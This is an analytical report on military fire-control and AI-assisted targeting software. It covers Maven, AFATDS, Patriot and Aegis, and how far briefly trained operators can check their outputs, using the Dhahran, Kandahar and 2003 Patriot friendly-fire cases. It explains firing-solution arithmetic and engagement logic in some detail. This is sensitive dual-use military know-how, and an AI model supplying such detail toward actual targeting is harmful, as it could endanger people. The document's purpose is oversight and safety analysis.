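# Fire-control and targeting software: whether briefly trained operators can understand and check its decisions

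## What the software does and what its operators are asked to check

Fire control is the calculation and control needed to aim and fire a weapon at a chosen target. Gunners once did this with printed tables and plotting boards, but computers now do most of it. Targeting software, a newer class of program, proposes what to strike. Armed forces keep people at the controls of both, partly to notice when the output is wrong. Some of these operators learned the work in a short course, and others learned it largely in their unit. Whether they can catch an error in time depends first on what the software does and how much of that they can see.

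### One engagement, step by step

The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on a target that appears at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Such a target might be a truck carrying a rocket launcher that drives out of a tree line beneath a drone.

The first step is to find a target, such as a truck. In Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting platform, a computer-vision model scans the video and puts a yellow box around the truck, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In Iraq and Afghanistan, an analyst had to watch the footage, and some of it went unwatched.

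Fixing the truck means establishing what it is and where it is, precisely enough to hit it. Air Force doctrine breaks identification into levels, in which the staff decide whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, then what type of vehicle it is, and then, where they can, what it intends to do. Maven lays data from other sensors over the same map, and a human analyst confirms or rejects the model's label. The software then keeps a track, which is a running record of one detected object with its position, speed and presumed identity. If the sensors lose the truck, the staff may have to fix it again, or find it again.

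The decision is made in the fourth step, confusingly named "target". Staff compare the truck with the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the law of war, estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. According to the doctrine, this can be the longest step. Maven shortens part of it by using an algorithm to rank the available weapons and letting the user compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. If staff choose a howitzer, an artillery computer calculates the firing solution, meaning the direction, elevation, fuze and other settings for the shot. Someone confirms again that the target is hostile, and the order goes to the gun. Afterwards, the sensors are used to assess the damage.

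Software is now used in every one of these steps. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the same work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. That was slow, but it gave several people a chance to notice a mistake. Using a single screen removes some of those chances unless someone deliberately restores them.

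### Artillery computers, air defence and target selection

An artillery computer usually starts from a target that somebody else has chosen. The American one is the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which the U.S. Army described in 2012 as pairing targets with weapons and automating the planning and control of fire support, from mortars to naval guns. The U.S. Army's *Ft. Sill Artillery Soldiers test updates to advanced high-tech targeting systems* explains that it exchanges data with howitzers and rocket launchers. Its typical output is a set of numbers, which a second person can in principle recalculate by another method.

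A single air-defence system carries out nearly the whole sequence in a very short time. The US Army's ground-based Patriot and the US Navy's ship-based Aegis detect aircraft and missiles, classify them and guide the interceptors. NAVSEA, the Navy command that buys and maintains its ships, advertises that Aegis's automation "minimizes operator dependency". But Bode and Watts (2021), who studied 28 air-defence systems, concluded in *Meaning-less Human Control* that decades of automation had gradually reduced meaningful human control over particular uses of force.

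Target-selection platforms are the newest family. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) groups Maven with Israel's Gospel and Lavender and Ukraine's Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva. It calls such programs decision-support systems because a person can accept or reject their suggestions. Each suggestion is a claim about the world, such as that a certain vehicle belongs to the enemy, and nobody can verify it by redoing a calculation. The families overlap (AFATDS also matches weapons to targets), but the difference in output matters a good deal to anyone who has to check it.

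### What happens if the operator does nothing

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only after a person authorises it, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless a person stops it. The screens and the crew may be the same in both, but a confused operator who hesitates holds back a shot in semi-automatic mode and allows one in automatic mode.

Neither default is safe in every situation. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to take part in each stage of the engagement, so crews use automatic mode against them. But a wrongly classified aircraft may be friendly, and Patriot units shot down a British and an American jet in 2003. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, thinks the designers provided too few options between the two settings. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that operators have few points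 at which they can influence the system's logic in automatic mode, so they can only accept that mode as a whole or switch it off.

The engineer Thomas Sheridan devised a finer scale with ten levels of automation, which *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces for an air-defence audience. At level one the computer offers no help, and at level ten it acts alone and ignores the operator. At level five it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level six it gives the operator a limited time to veto before it acts. Patriot's two modes closely match levels five and six, so the change from requiring approval to allowing a veto is one level. Maven, as shown in public demonstrations, is at or below level five because it narrows the options, ranks them and waits for an order.

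US policy uses other words for much the same thing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that Pentagon rules sort weapons by the operator's role, not by how sophisticated the technology is. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human "in the loop". A supervised one has a human "on the loop", who can monitor and halt an engagement. A fully autonomous one selects and engages targets with no further intervention. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says people routinely conflate these categories. The definitions may also change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the governing directive within 90 days.

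The modes reflect a change in the operator's job. A gunner who aims a gun by hand sees where the shell lands and corrects the next one. Under supervisory control, a person monitors an automated process and intervenes when it goes wrong. Hawley and colleagues describe this as the operator controlling a computer that controls the process. A Patriot operator therefore gets most of their information about the sky from the same system whose output they have to check. This makes an independent check, which uses different data or a different method from those behind the output, much more useful than a second look at the same screen.

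Hawley and colleagues also borrow a classification of work from the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen. Skill-based work is done without conscious thought, like typing a familiar command. Rule-based work applies a stored procedure. Knowledge-based work is needed when no procedure fits and the person has to reason from an understanding of the system. Automation takes over most of the skill-based work and much of the rule-based work, and leaves the knowledge-based work to people. This makes an operator's job easier on ordinary days but harder when something goes wrong, and a short course has to prepare people for both.

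### Inputs, outputs and methods

Checking the software can mean several different tasks. The simplest is confirming that the inputs are right. For example, an observer reads a grid reference over the radio, and the operator at the artillery computer compares the digits on the screen with those in the message. If two digits have been swapped, the computer will correctly calculate a firing solution for the wrong location. To catch the error, the operator needs to know what each entry means and where it came from, and needs access to the original message, but doesn't need to understand ballistics. On a target-selection platform, the equivalent check might be how old a database entry is, which can be hard to find out.

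Judging whether an output is plausible requires more of an operator. Suppose an air-defence system labels a track as an incoming missile, but the object is flying slowly along an airliner's usual route. The display contains no formal error, so the operator will notice the mistake only if they know how missiles and airliners behave and what traffic to expect that morning. Operators can also wrongly reject a correct output. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly and the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. The detection rate, the share of the software's errors that an operator catches, is therefore not enough to measure how good an operator is, because someone who rejected every output would score perfectly.

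Hardest of all is knowing when the method itself fails. The clearest example is a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in February 1991, which GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, reconstructs. To follow a missile, Patriot's computer predicted where it would appear next and told the radar to process only that patch of sky, the "range gate". The prediction used the missile's velocity and the time. The system's clock counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number, and the computer had to convert the count into a real number in registers only 24 bits long. The conversion lost a little precision, and the loss grew in proportion to how long the system had been running:

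| Hours of continuous running | Error in calculated time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of continuous operation, the radar searched for targets in the wrong place. The Patriot battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when an Iraqi Scud missile arrived. The battery did not engage the Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

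Neither of the easier checks would have helped that crew, because nobody had entered a wrong figure and the system failed by doing nothing, which left no strange output to doubt. The crew did not know that accuracy declines the longer the system runs, or that a restart of 60 to 90 seconds sets the clock back to zero. Long service would probably not have taught them this, since the Army had designed Patriot to run for only a few hours at one site.

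Operators can know a method's limits only if someone who understands the method passes them on in a form the crew can use. The Patriot Project Office, which maintained the software, had the data to work out such a limit. Israeli data that reached it two weeks before the attack at Dhahran showed the range gate shifting by 20 per cent after eight hours, or 2.5 per cent an hour. Tracking failed at 50 per cent, so the safe limit was about 20 hours, but the office did not do this calculation. On 21 February it warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long, because it assumed nobody would run a battery for that long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

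### Four reasons an operator cannot see inside

Opacity is the degree to which an operator cannot see which data, rules or settings produced an output. It has several causes, which require different remedies.

Some of the difficulty comes from hidden settings. A Patriot commander can keep the launchers on standby so that a system in automatic mode will not fire. Ordering them to "ready" sounds like a preparation, but in automatic mode it lets the system fire. In 2003 an officer gave that order and the system fired, because the officer either did not know or had forgotten which mode the batteries were in. The logic is simple enough to teach in a minute, but the person giving the order does not have the mode in view. A better display might fix that.

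Complexity is harder to fix, because good documentation might cover every link between a system's data sources and still be useless to a person with a minute to decide. US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 separate data sources in 2024, CSIS reports, and the number has since grown. The Dhahran fault was also hard to see for this reason. The GAO team confirmed it by going through the assembly-language programs and selected machine instructions. A crew cannot do this work, which an auditor can do in a few months.

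Software can also be opaque because companies and governments deliberately conceal how it works. Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019), which condenses an essay on machine learning by a scholar named Burrell, treats this as a separate kind of opacity from a reader's inability to follow code. Maven runs on the commercial platform of the data company Palantir, and CSIS relied partly on unpublished company documents to describe it. An operator with a security clearance will see more than an outside researcher, though not necessarily the vendor's methods. A contract or a change of classification could make those methods available.

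No contract can do the same for a learned model. The network that draws the yellow box learned its behaviour from examples, and contains no written rule for "rocket launcher" that an auditor could look up. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that it may never be possible to make many existing systems of this kind transparent, and that models with built-in explanations can be just as opaque as those without. Operators are left with knowledge of how the system behaves. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) compares training on such a system to getting to know a new colleague. The comparison has some merit and supports learning on the job, but unlike a colleague, the system can change with a software update. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the 1991 conflict alone.

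### Courses and unit experience

Formal training is instruction in a school or set course, with a syllabus and an assessment. On-the-job training is learning in the unit while doing the work, usually under a more experienced colleague. In practice the two are mixed. Patriot soldiers, whose preparation is unusually well documented, train at an institution and then with their unit, which certifies crews for its operational rotation. Hawley and colleagues wanted to mix the two more deliberately over a whole career. People would learn to monitor and intervene, work in that role for a time, and only then return for the next stage.

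A short course followed by experience in a unit therefore seems to be the usual case, although the evidence comes mainly from Patriot. The extreme case is an operator trained only on the job, with no syllabus or assessment. That operator learns about the system's limits only from what colleagues happen to know and what goes wrong on shift.

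## Artillery computers: how an aiming solution is calculated and checked

A second person can recalculate an artillery computer's answer with only a map, a protractor and a book of printed tables. This check can expose some errors in seconds, but even a careful hand calculation will miss an error if it starts from the same wrong figure the computer used.

### What goes into a firing solution

A howitzer crew usually can't see its target. An observer who can see it radios its position to a fire direction centre, a small team that turns the position into settings for the guns. The team needs to know the position and altitude of both the gun and the target. It also needs the muzzle velocity, the speed at which the shell leaves the barrel, and the air conditions along the shell's path.

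Printed firing tables simplify the calculation by assuming standard conditions. The U.S. Marine Corps manual on cannon gunnery lists them: air at 59°F, propellant at 70°F, no wind, a level gun, a target at the same altitude as the gun, and an earth that does not rotate. No real shot meets all of these conditions, so each departure needs a correction. In a hand calculation, each correction is a separate step on paper and a colleague can see if one is missing, whereas a computer makes its corrections internally and displays the result.

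In a vacuum, a shell's range grows with the square of its muzzle velocity, so a shell that leaves the barrel 1 per cent slower than expected falls about 2 per cent short, or 300 metres at a range of 15 km. Air resistance makes the error smaller, but it is still too large to ignore. Muzzle velocity varies between manufacturing lots of propellant, so Gracey, Higgins and Limpert, in *Killing the Kill Chain*, want units to track every lot separately. The three soldiers coach artillery units at the US Army's exercise centre at Hohenfels in Germany, where they often see supply staff count only the total amount of propellant. The fire direction centre then has to sort out the lots itself, which delays the mission.

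### What AFATDS does with the inputs

AFATDS began as a tool for choosing which unit should fire, with what ammunition and in what order. An older machine, the battery computer system, calculated the gun settings. A new version of AFATDS, which the Army planned to field from April 2002, did both jobs. The Army's artillery magazine, Field Artillery (2002), explained its screens that spring.

The software ranks requests for fire by value rather than by order of arrival. Each request gets a value between 0 and 100, a weighted average of up to four factors. In the magazine's example, the type of target counts for 70 per cent, the priority of the unit asking for fire for 20 per cent, and the target's presence in an area of special interest for 10 per cent. An enemy rocket launcher that scores 90 for its type and nothing on the other two factors gets a value of 63. A mortar that scores 40 for its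 type and 100 on both other factors gets 28 + 20 + 10 = 58, so the launcher goes first. If the commander changes the weights to 60, 25 and 15, the launcher drops to 54 and the mortar rises to 64, so the mortar goes first. An operator who sees only the two totals cannot tell whether the targets or the weights have changed.

The commander also decides which missions stop on an operator's screen. A rule called an intervention point holds certain missions for review, and the rest go on to the firing unit automatically. Colonel James Boatner, who managed the Army's requirements for the system, wrote in Field Artillery that artillery could not respond quickly if every mission stopped at every headquarters. He recommended "management by exception". A Patriot crew chooses between semi-automatic and automatic mode for the system as a whole, whereas an AFATDS unit makes a similar choice for each category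 of mission. (People still have to load and fire the howitzer.)

Boatner advised units to review any mission that the software recommends refusing, and any that needs another unit's clearance. Both rules direct attention to missions that are likely to have problems. But one of his examples holds routine missions with a value below 50 for review and lets the more valuable and more urgent ones through. The value only measures how much the commander wants to hit the target, so this rule saves time on important missions by removing a chance to catch mistakes in them, such as a mistyped altitude.

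When a mission does stop, the fire direction officer has to open the technical solution before accepting it. The magazine's sample screen lists six guns, each of which is to fire a high-explosive shell with charge four and a fuze that bursts on impact. The deflection, which is the barrel's horizontal direction measured from a reference point, is 2495 mils. The quadrant elevation, which is the barrel's angle above the horizontal, is 483 mils, or about 27 degrees, as there are 6,400 mils in a circle. The flight time is 31 seconds. The officer can accept the solution, change it and have the software recalculate, or refuse the mission.

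For a towed howitzer, AFATDS sends the complete solution to a display at the gun, and the crew sets the two angles and prepares the ammunition. The self-propelled Paladin has its own computer, so AFATDS can send it either finished settings or only the target. If AFATDS sends only the target, the Paladin's computer does the ballistic calculation, but it still relies on the target position that AFATDS supplied.

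A gun crew can therefore confirm that it has applied the numbers correctly, which is worth doing because errors can kill. *Reunion gives some Soldiers closure* (Crawley, 2009) recounts how a round with too much propellant killed three trainees and a drill sergeant at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, in 1989. But nobody can tell from a deflection of 2495 alone which hill the shell will hit. That takes a map and the gun's position, and the people who have both are usually in the fire direction centre.

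### Two errors worked through

If the deflection is wrong by 10 mils and the target is 15 km away, the shot will land about 147 metres to one side (15,000 × 2π × 10 ÷ 6,400). A gunner can estimate this in their head as 10 × 15 = 150 metres, because one mil covers about one metre at a distance of one kilometre.

A 10-mil error in direction is just over half a degree, too small to see by looking at the barrel. If only one gun has the error, its setting will probably stand out, since all six guns in the sample share the same deflection. If every gun has it, someone has to check the direction by marking the gun and the target on a gridded chart and measuring the angle with a protractor. This measurement leaves out the corrections for wind and the sideways drift of a spinning shell, which can amount to several mils at long range. An error of 100 mils, which would move the impact by nearly 1.5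 km, would still be obvious on the chart, but to catch a 10-mil error the person checking has to work out the corrections too.

Altitude errors behave differently. Say the operator leaves the target's altitude at zero, but the ground there is 300 metres higher. The computer calculates a path that reaches zero altitude at the target's position on the map. The shell meets the higher ground before it gets there. If it is descending at 45 degrees, it travels one metre forward for every metre it drops, so it lands about 300 metres short. In general, the shortfall is the altitude error divided by the tangent of the angle of descent:

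| Angle of descent | Shortfall from a 300-metre altitude error |
|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 520 metres |
| 45 degrees | 300 metres |
| 60 degrees | 173 metres |

The formula assumes that the last stretch of the shell's path is straight and the ground around the target is level. Even so, it shows that the same typing mistake causes a larger miss when the shell comes in at a shallow angle.

A simple chart would not reveal this error, because the distance and direction are both correct and the elevation on the screen looks normal for the range. A second computer that received the same message would produce the same wrong setting. However, the input screen shows a zero in the altitude box, and anyone who can read the contour lines on a map can see that the target is not at sea level. A full hand calculation also helps, because the tables assume that gun and target are at the same height, so the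 person using them has to work out the difference.

A crew without a computer has a fair chance of noticing a large direction error from the output alone, but it has to look at the inputs to find the altitude error.

The software's own safety checks don't necessarily help. AFATDS compares the target with protected areas and other units' zones, and adds a buffer around the aim point. According to Field Artillery, the Army's guide recommended 300 metres for cannon, and the altitude error above would use up all of it. The 4th Infantry Division doubled the buffer to 600 metres in an exercise set in a populated area, even though this produced many more requests for clearance. But a buffer of any size surrounds the intended point of impact, even if an error will send the shell elsewhere. The version fielded in 2002 also displayed symbols for friendly units on the map, but a symbol close to the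 target did not trigger a request for clearance, and an operator could easily miss this limit. Boatner expected a later update to add that check.

### Fort Drum, March 2002

On 20 March 2002, two howitzer shells landed near a mess tent at Fort Drum, New York, where soldiers were eating breakfast. Associated Press' *Training accident kills one soldier, injures 14 others* (2002) reported that the soldiers were about 200 yards outside the target area. A second soldier died that night. AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent* (2002) reported that the shells landed about a mile and a half short of their target.

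Some later accounts blame an altitude that the software had filled in by default. Neither news report gives a cause, and the distance makes this explanation harder to accept without more detail. By the arithmetic above, a distance of a mile and a half (about 2,400 metres) would require an equally large altitude error at a 45-degree descent, and the highest mountain in New York State is only about 1,600 metres. A flatter path would require a smaller error, but the reports don't give the angle of descent or the target's altitude.

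The date also makes it doubtful that AFATDS calculated the gun settings at Fort Drum. The version that could do so was not due to reach units until the following month. If a computer produced them, it was probably an older one, although an earlier version of AFATDS could have given that computer a wrong altitude.

The default-altitude account therefore describes a plausible type of accident, but it has not been proven to explain this one. If it is true, design and training both contributed, because the program treated an empty altitude field as a real altitude and the crew either did not know this or did not look at it.

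### The GPS receiver near Kandahar

The bombing of 5 December 2001 in Afghanistan is better documented, though mainly by anonymous officials who spoke before the military had finished its review. An American air controller on the ground was directing a B-52 bomber against a Taliban position north of Kandahar, but the 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb landed on his own side, close to Hamid Karzai, who became Afghanistan's interim leader. It killed three American soldiers and a disputed number of their Afghan allies. Loeb (2002), in *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*, reports five Afghan deaths, while the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* reports about 25, based on local people's accounts.

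A senior defence official described the sequence to Loeb. The controller had used a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the Taliban position in degrees, minutes and seconds for a Navy jet. Minutes later he calculated it again in decimal degrees, the format the bomber crew needed. Then the battery died, and when he replaced it, the receiver displayed its own coordinates. He read these to the B-52 crew without realising they were not the Taliban position.

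The receiver displayed a correct position, the controller passed it on accurately, and the bomb went where the crew sent it. The official called the error "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and said it broke no procedure. He also said the Air Force and the Army had a serious training problem, because their people needed to know what the receiver did after a battery change.

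He was right that this can easily be taught in one sentence. But it only needed teaching because of the design, which also made the mistake hard to spot, since one set of coordinates looks much like another. The controller could have checked the new coordinates against the position he had just given the Navy jet, but that was in the other format. A latitude of 31° 45′ 30″, for example, becomes 31.7583° in decimals, so he could not have compared the two at a glance. Plotting the new coordinates on a map would have shown that they marked his own hilltop. Both training and design failed here, and a receiver that came back on with an empty target field would have protected even a controller who had never heard of the problem.

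More general training might not have helped. Loeb calls the man a combat controller, while the Los Angeles Times describes him as a member of a tactical air control party, a job with less training. Whichever is correct, the official described a gap across two services rather than one poorly prepared airman. Time's *The Curse of Friendly Fire*, an article about another strike on American troops, later repeated the battery account as settled fact.

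The lessons of an accident did not always reach other units. When Jeff Gibbs began managing the US Marines' M198 howitzer in October 2001, the Corps had no central way of reviewing artillery accidents. Gibbs told Marine Corps Systems Command that units fixed problems locally and nobody applied the solutions across the Corps. He set out to connect these local fixes through a common method of assessing risk.

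### Why the school cut manual gunnery and restored it

Around 2009, the Field Artillery School at Fort Sill began to teach less manual gunnery. Its assistant commandant, Colonel Samuel Saine, told the Army's news service in 2019 that the school did this because units could by then use AFATDS in all situations and it had made firing much faster. Then electronic warfare shut down systems in Crimea and Ukraine, and cyberattacks disabled automation at civilian companies. *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'* (Sheftick, 2019) reports that by July 2019 the school was putting manual methods back into all its courses, from those for recruits to the one for colonels about to take command.

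The school mainly wanted a backup for when the computers fail. Staff Sergeant Chad Payne, who taught fire control specialists there, also argued that soldiers who don't understand the chart won't understand what the automated system is doing for them. His students plotted on maps and learned the mathematics, and moved on to AFATDS only after the instructors were sure they had grasped the basics. Saine said the change had made soldiers and leaders more proficient because they better understood how everything worked together.

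The altitude example gives some support to Payne's argument. Someone who has worked out a height difference by hand knows why the altitude box matters and roughly what a wrong entry will do. But Saine offered no measurements, and being proficient at gunnery does not necessarily mean detecting most errors. A later section covers experiments on skill loss and missed errors, which test the idea more directly. Working with a chart also teaches soldiers ballistics but not how a particular program works, such as what it does with an empty box or which missions the intervention rules let through.

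There are also strong reasons to rely on the computer. A soldier calculating by hand has to look up figures and add corrections, often in a hurry, and when tired can make a mistake at any step. The computer does not make these arithmetic mistakes. It is also much faster, which matters to troops waiting for support and to a battery that has to move before the enemy fires back. Palmer (2004), in *The Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System Proves Successful in Battle*, credits AFATDS with preventing friendly-fire accidents in Iraq by giving the whole theatre a common picture of fire support. The article is a showcase for a successful software project, so it is weak evidence of how many accidents the system prevented, but the mechanism is believable because a gunner with a chart cannot keep track of hundreds of moving units.

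Gracey and colleagues also report that in exercises at Hohenfels, units that tracked ammunition only by hand reacted significantly more slowly and often ran critically short of it.

All this is a good reason to let the computer produce the solution, but a weaker reason to stop using the chart as a check, since the two methods tend to fail in different ways. A fire direction centre doesn't have time to plot every mission by hand in a fast battle, but it could plot the first one from each new position, when a wrong gun location or a bad setting would spoil every shot that followed.

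### What soldiers learn now

The return to manual methods was still uneven in 2019. Fire control specialists learned the charts in their first course, but the first course for cannon crews mostly left out sighting a howitzer manually, which was a task for the gunner, normally a sergeant. Sheftick reports that some instructors demonstrated it anyway, and the school emphasised it in a later course for sergeants. So a new crew member could spend years at the gun before learning it formally.

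That account is now seven years old and predates the Army's newest artillery software, so it cannot establish what a recruit learns in 2026. Gracey and colleagues, whose article cites manuals from as late as 2024, describe problems that appear after the course. Units arrive for exercises with incomplete databases, so some fire missions never reach every headquarters that needs them. Units also often fail to update their ammunition records after firing. Many take little part in the regular digital training that would expose these faults, and treat technical rehearsals as "check-the-box" exercises. Gracey and colleagues give no counts, and their evidence comes from one exercise centre. The faults they list are mostly bad inputs, which are the easiest kind for a crew to catch. They recommend checking ammunition after every mission and having every operator, including the most junior, practise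 data entry under stress.

### Simpler software and more frequent updates

The Army is replacing AFATDS with a new program, the AFATDS Artillery Execution Suite (AXS). According to slides by Savage-Knepshield, an Army human factors engineer, the original grew out of research that began in 1981 and was first fielded in 1996. The goal given in the slides is to cut training from 120 hours to 40. In 2002, units that already used AFATDS received 120 hours of instruction just to move to the version that calculated gun settings.

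In July 2024, soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division tried AXS at Fort Drum. They had never seen it and received no formal guidance. *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade* (Kress and Castillo, 2025) reports that the soldiers generally succeeded at the tasks testers gave them, which included adding units, creating a target and installing plug-ins. One sergeant said he would be "perfect" on it within two or three hours. The soldiers also suggested more than 40 changes, including a search function and clearer colours for targets on the map.

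Kress and Castillo both worked for the office that runs the programme, so some enthusiasm is to be expected. The result is still encouraging, because an operator who is not hunting for a button has more attention left for the numbers. But none of the tasks they list tested whether operators could notice that a target was wrong, which is a different skill from creating one. A soldier could pass a usability test by quickly creating a target with an altitude of zero, even though that error could endanger people like those in the mess tent. Crews lose little if the Army saves 80 hours by removing menus that people had to memorise. But if it also drops the hours that explain defaults and limits, the software will be no easier to check, even though it will be easier to use.

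AXS also changes how soldiers get updates. The old program was one large block of software that needed an extensive process to change. A specialist in the division told Kress and Castillo that the AXS developers send each improvement as soon as it is ready. The Army planned to extend AXS to more units in fiscal year 2025. The Patriot failure at Dhahran shows the value of fast delivery, since the corrected software arrived one day too late. But each update can also change behavior that soldiers have already learned, such as how the software treats an empty altitude box.

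The Army could attach a three-week course to a major new version in 2002. It can't do that for every small change, so crews will have to learn about most of them in the unit, from release notes or from each other. A fire direction centre could check each update with fairly little effort by keeping a few practice missions with hand-calculated answers, including one with a target on high ground, and running them after the update is installed. If the new answer differs from the old one, somebody has to find out why before the next live mission.

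## Air defence: how Patriot and Aegis crews came to fire on friendly aircraft

An air-defence crew often has about a minute to decide whether to fire, whereas an artillery crew can usually hold a shot while somebody looks at a map. An air-defence crew that waits too long may be hit by the missile it is trying to identify. Under this pressure, US crews shot down two friendly jets in 2003, over Kuwait and Iraq, and another over the Red Sea in 2024.

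### From radar echo to launch

A radar sends out pulses and detects their echoes. When several echoes fit a plausible path, the computer opens a track and then classifies the object. Patriot's software does this by comparing the object's flight path and other characteristics with a programmed description of each type of threat. According to MIT Technology Review, the result appears on the operator's screen as an icon. The icon for a missile looks the same whether the match was close or marginal.

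The system also sends a query by IFF (identification friend or foe), which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. Coalition aircraft in Iraq used an unencrypted code called Mode 1 and an encrypted one called Mode 4, and US forces have since moved to Mode 5. A valid reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing reply is much harder to interpret, because the object may be an enemy missile or a friendly jet with a broken transponder, or the equipment that sends the query and receives the answer may be faulty.

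Hawley divides a Patriot engagement into four stages. The radar detects and classifies the object, and the crew adds any information it has from other sources. Someone then applies the rules of engagement to decide whether the object is a valid target. Finally, the system fires. The crew can intervene at several points by questioning the classification, asking headquarters about the track, withholding permission to fire or destroying the interceptor in flight.

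Automatic mode removes the most useful of these, the need for permission. The software goes from classification to launch by itself, giving the crew few chances to intervene, which Hawley calls "decision leverage points". The crew can halt the engagement only if they realise in time that something is wrong.

One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that they had adapted the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to destroy nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are more likely to be ambiguous. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance that units should not use automatic mode, but it came to rely on the mode after the Scud attacks of 1991.

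### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Shortly before midnight GMT, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The battery was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado, the second of a pair, began its descent, the battery's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, coming directly towards the crew. The crew queried the track by IFF (identification friend or foe), got no answer and fired. The missile hit the jet at about 18,000 feet and killed both airmen instantly.

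The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which traced the false symbol to the software's criteria. These were very broad because programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. No crew could have corrected them in the minute or so it had, but a crew that knew how broad they were would have had a reason to doubt the symbol.

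The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm it. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches at the right times, but there is no firm evidence that the jet answered any query during the mission. The inquiry thought the most likely cause was a kind of power failure that the cockpit did not necessarily display. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but the airmen would not have known they needed to use it.

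The battery had not loaded its Mode 1 codes either, which the inquiry concluded made the accident more likely. But if a power failure had disabled the whole transponder, the Tornado could not have answered in Mode 1 or Mode 4.

Asking somebody with a wider view of the sky would have been a better check, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had no data link of its own and could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture would probably have let the crew recognise a friendly jet even without a working IFF.

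Waiting might also have prevented the shooting, because the inquiry judged that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. The training made sense because a real anti-radiation missile would have killed a crew that hesitated, but it left out false alarms and the particular threats in Iraq.

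The ministry describes the crew as fully trained, and FlightGlobal calls them newly trained. Both can be true of soldiers who have just passed the course. The crew did what the course had taught, so a longer version of it might only have made them respond the same way faster.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, but they also wanted to keep automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Hawley describes their compromise, which was to leave the system in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby. This gave the launcher setting a new importance:

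| Engagement mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

On 2 April, Patriot displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries under him to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an engagement he might then order. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

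The interceptor was a PAC-3, which destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own seeker for the final approach. The seeker detected no ballistic missile where the track had been, but it detected a US Navy F/A-18. CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet* reported that the jet was lost near Karbala, about 50 miles south of Baghdad. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

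NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* instead reports that, according to the military's summary, two Patriot batteries mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile. The difference matters when designing a check. If the system has misclassified a real aircraft, a working IFF or a call to an air controller can correct the mistake. But a false track has no aircraft behind it, so an IFF query gets no reply, which is also what a crew would expect from a missile. Hawley's version is more detailed and better explains why he doubts that the launch crew ever knew it had engaged a jet.

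An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it held that there was enough evidence after the launch to show that he should have stopped the engagement. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and the board's reasoning was clear hindsight bias, because the crews had done what their training and commanders encouraged.

The board had a point, since Patriot lets an operator abort a missile in flight, and an officer commanding it should do so when the evidence is there. But the director would have had to realise, in very little time, both that his order had caused a launch and that the ballistic missile on the screen did not exist. If he realised only the first, he would have had good reason to let the interceptor continue.

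According to NBC News, the military's published summary stated that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but it gave no details. Without those details, it is hard to judge how much the director could have seen. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) quotes a US Central Command spokeswoman as saying that "no disciplinary action was warranted". The command took more than 20 months to release the findings.

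### What the 18 per cent means

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the most often quoted figure on these events. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two (18 per cent) against friendly aircraft.

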